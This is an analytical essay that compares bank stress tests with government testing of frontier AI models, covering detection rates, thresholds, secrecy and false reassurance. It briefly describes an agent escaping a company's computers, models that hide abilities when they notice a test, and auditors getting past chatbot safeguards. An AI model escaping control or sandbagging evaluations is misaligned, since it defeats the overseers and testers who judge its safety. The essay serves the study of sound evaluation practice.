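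The hurdle is harder to reproduce in AI tests. A capital ratio compares a bank's resources with its losses, and both are sums of money. A score of three successes in ten attempts has no such built-in relation to harm. AISI works out the steps by which a model could contribute to a disaster, then decides in advance which test results would show that the model had crossed a threshold. Few such thresholds are public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal for regulating advanced AI and finds the proposal's threshold definitions and measurement methods much less developed than its legal provisions. The June 2026 executive order does not publicly define the models it covers either, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

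European supervisors left a government default out of their 2010 and 2011 stress tests, and AI testers may have a similar gap. When the American centre took the name CAISI, the announcement promised a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* notes that the announcement did not mention loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. The comparison is imperfect because European officials knew how to calculate losses from a default and had political reasons not to, while methods for testing loss of control are still new. The announcement also listed those risks only as examples, so CAISI may have tested for loss of control anyway.

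Testers can choose the right subject and still miss problems because of how they measure it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (2026) that earlier tests of AI agents checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could make a serious mistake along the way and still pass. Dexia passed its 2011 stress test for a similar reason, since the test did not check whether the bank could keep borrowing.

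One way to find such gaps is a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and works back to what would cause it. A supervisor who asked what would destroy Dexia would soon have thought of its short-term lenders. For an AI agent, testers could start with its escape from a company's computers and list what it would need, such as a password, a route to the internet and a way to avoid notice. They could then test whether it could get each one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* recommends reverse tests when nobody can list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which it describes as the usual situation with AI agents. Schuermann, in his paper for the Systemic Risk Centre, also wants bank supervisors to use them more. Reverse tests still depend on somebody thinking of the failure and being willing to test for it.

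In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr said the government's backstop played a big role in the success of the 2009 test, and that having public money at stake made rigour and openness "doubly important". For AI tests, the counterpart of that money is a prepared response to a bad finding, which could include the power to delay a release, stronger safeguards, and time for hospitals or power companies to repair their systems. The 30 days of early access in the June order provide some of that time.

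However, a prepared response does not protect the developer. If a bad finding delays a model, the developer loses sales and has no public money to cover the loss. Where testing is voluntary, the developer can avoid that risk by refusing to give testers access to the model.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability (the numbers here are invented). A lenient test detects the ability in 40 percent of the models that have it, and a demanding test detects it in 90 percent. Assume that neither test raises false alarms.

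Of 100 such models, 20 have the ability. The lenient test catches 8 of them, so 92 models get a clean result, and 12 of those 92, or 13 percent, are dangerous. The demanding test catches 18 and leaves 2 dangerous models among 82, or about 2 percent. In general, if *p* is the chance before the test and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean result is:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Chance before the test | After a clean result, 40% detection | After a clean result, 90% detection |
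|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 13% | 2% |
| 50% | 38% | 9% |
| 80% | 71% | 29% |

The lower rows show what happens when models improve and the test stays the same. After a clean result on the demanding test, the chance of danger is 2 percent if the ability was unlikely to begin with and 29 percent if it was expected. Testers therefore have to keep improving their tests for a clean result to provide the same assurance.

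Repetition helps only if each test can catch what the others miss. Five independent lenient tests would together detect about 92 percent of cases, slightly more than one demanding test. But if all five miss the same models, for example because none gives the model internet access, the fifth clean result adds nothing to the first.

The order of tests also matters. AISI described running quick automated tests over a few days, then more thorough tests only if the quick ones find something concerning. The most thorough use outside experts and can take several weeks. This saves time, but if the quick tests catch 40 percent of dangerous models, the whole sequence cannot catch more than that. AISI calls it an open question how often the quick tests miss something concerning. Testers could measure this by running the thorough tests on a sample of models that passed the quick ones. Bank supervisors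 have no equivalent check, because only a real recession would show which of their results were wrong.

A detection rate also differs from the success rates that AISI publishes, although the two are related. If a model completes an attack three times in ten, a test with one attempt will usually miss that ability, but a test with ten will almost always detect it. Changing the number of attempts is therefore one of the easiest ways to make a test more or less lenient.

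A test can detect some dangers more reliably than others. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of testing AI for such capabilities, treats the detection rate as varying with the level of danger a tester is looking for. For example, the same set of tests might catch 90 percent of the AI models that can break into an undefended network but only 40 percent of those that can break into a defended one. A clean result would be reassuring about the first danger but would offer little reassurance about the second.

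If readers can't tell whether a government ran a lenient or a demanding test, and think the two equally likely, they will put the chance of danger at 8 percent after a clean result. A careful tester can lower that estimate to 2 percent by publishing convincing details of its method, so it has a reason to be open that a careless tester lacks. A careful tester that keeps its benchmark classified gives up this advantage. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but not released it.

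### Reassurance or discovery

A government that wants its AI companies to succeed may prefer results that keep people calm, and there are reasonable arguments for this. An alarming report about one dangerous ability could discourage hospitals from using a model that would help them read scans, or push a parliament to pass a hasty law. Such findings are also easy to misread.

In spring 2026, for example, investigators from GAO, Congress's audit office, got around the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained information that could help somebody plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Anthropic questioned whether this gave an attacker any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a gain in speed was outside its investigation, as IBTimes UK's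 *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports. A reader who saw only the headline would probably have assumed the advantage was large.

The argument for reassuring the public is even weaker for AI than for banks. Investors' confidence can help a weak bank recover, which is one reason to let some weak banks pass. Public confidence does not make a dangerous AI model any safer. If a model can help someone break into a power company, it can still do so after a government has told everyone that it can't, and the power company then has less reason to prepare.

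False reassurance also damages later tests. In the 1990s, British governments assured the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to people. According to the summary of the official inquiry's 2000 report in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, the government did not lie. It believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an alarmist reaction, but it made a mistake by campaigning to reassure people. According to the Health Foundation, the campaign undermined public confidence, and the inquiry advised governments to be open about risks even when harm to people seems unlikely.

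British officials believed the reassurance they gave, and false reassurance given in good faith is the more likely danger with AI tests as well. A minister who reads that a model passed a lenient test may believe the model is safe and tell the public so.

Distrust of officials can make a demanding test no more informative to the public than a weak one. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that officials would announce a clean result whatever they found. A test that detects 90 percent of dangerous models is then only as informative to them as a trusted test that detects 45 percent. After a clean result, they would put the chance of danger at 12 percent, instead of 2 percent if they fully trusted the officials.

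The American centre's silence since June is poor evidence that officials will soften its findings to please the industry, as critics fear. A government that mainly wanted to reassure people would publish the good results, and the silence could equally come from a wish for secrecy. But in Carré's model of banks, creditors grow more suspicious the longer a regulator that can hide bad news says nothing, and the public may react the same way.

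### Where the comparison breaks down

More capital fixes a bank's shortfall, whatever caused it, but a bad finding from an AI test has no general remedy. A developer can add filters, retrain the model to refuse harmful requests, or limit who may use it, but attackers may get past these measures, and none of them works once people have downloaded the model. American supervisors could tell Citigroup exactly how much capital it needed, while an AI tester usually cannot say how much more safeguarding would be enough.

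A bad test result for an AI system also does not start anything like a bank run, because a chatbot's user loses nothing if others stop using it. But publishing the result could help attackers, so GAO withheld its methods and did not say which chatbot produced which results.

This hid the differences between companies, as the European test of 2009 did with banks. In GAO's case, naming the chatbots could have misled people, because the investigators tested two of them with one scenario and two with another, and ran too few trials for a fair comparison. But withholding the names also gave each company less reason to fear being the worst of the four.

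Banks change slowly enough for an annual test, though *Bank stress tests are too important to be left to regulators*, an opinion piece in American Banker, objects that banks and their customers change continuously while the government gives every bank the same test. Change is a much bigger problem for AI tests. GAO published its findings on 18 November, about six months after the tests, and Google replied that the findings concerned earlier models. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported generally more refusals and safer answers, but nobody outside the company has checked this.

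An AI test result can go out of date even if the developer changes nothing. AISI suggests retesting a model when somebody finds a better way to get around its safeguards or releases software that makes it more capable. The nearest equivalent in banking would be loans that became riskier because someone outside the bank had published a new way to default on them.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), evaluators then have to guess how a model that knows it is being watched would behave outside the test. Banks know about their tests too, and may improve their balance sheets beforehand, but supervisors can look at the same accounts a month later. If a model behaved differently only during tests, records of its ordinary use might reveal the difference, but only if someone checked them. A model that noticed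 half of all tests and hid its ability each time would cut a detection rate of 90 percent to 45. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily hide anything, though, and nobody knows how often such models do.

AI has few market prices that could correct a tester's mistakes. Acharya and colleagues could check bank tests against share prices, and Ding and colleagues' case for a lenient pass mark depends on speculators who profit from exposing bad banks. But Google's share price reflects its advertising business far more than whether one of its models can help make a weapon. Independent evaluators do some of this checking, but AI companies can limit their access and stop using them, according to the Associated Press.

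### Which lessons hold

| Lesson from bank tests | For AI tests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people how hard the test was | Holds | A clean result means little without it |
| Fix the threshold before seeing the results | Holds | Nobody can be sure that a later threshold was not chosen to fit |
| Work back from a failure to find missing risks | Holds | Testers cannot list every danger |
| Have a response ready before testing | Holds in part | It makes candour easier, but money cannot remove an ability |
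| Hire outside reviewers | Holds in part | They can catch errors, but may lack time and access |
| Keep the test secret to prevent cheating | Holds in part | It applies to the questions, less to the method |
| Pass some weak cases to prevent panic | Fails | Confidence does not make a model safer |
| Let the market catch mistakes | Fails | Few prices reflect what a model can do |
| Test once a year | Fails | Models change within weeks |

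Irish and Spanish authorities hired outside firms after their own bank tests had lost credibility. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for the American AI testing programme before it fails. The director of the NSA both sets the standard for dangerous models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can find errors. Under the proposal, government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on money from AI developers, would assess models independently, and the agencies would still make the final decision. An extra assessor takes time, however, and a delay of a few weeks matters more in a 30-day window than it did in Spain. The banking evidence gives only limited support for a general rule, because American supervisors succeeded in 2009 without outside reviewers.

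AI testers need to distinguish between test questions and test conditions when deciding what to keep secret, a distinction that matters less in banking. The questions have to stay secret, and testers need to replace them, because developers could train their models on published ones. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* describes a milder version of this problem, in which predictable tests encourage banks to optimise for the test and neglect risks that are harder to detect. But publishing the number of attempts, the tools, the time limit and the rule for judging the result would give away few answers, and readers need these facts to estimate the detection rate.
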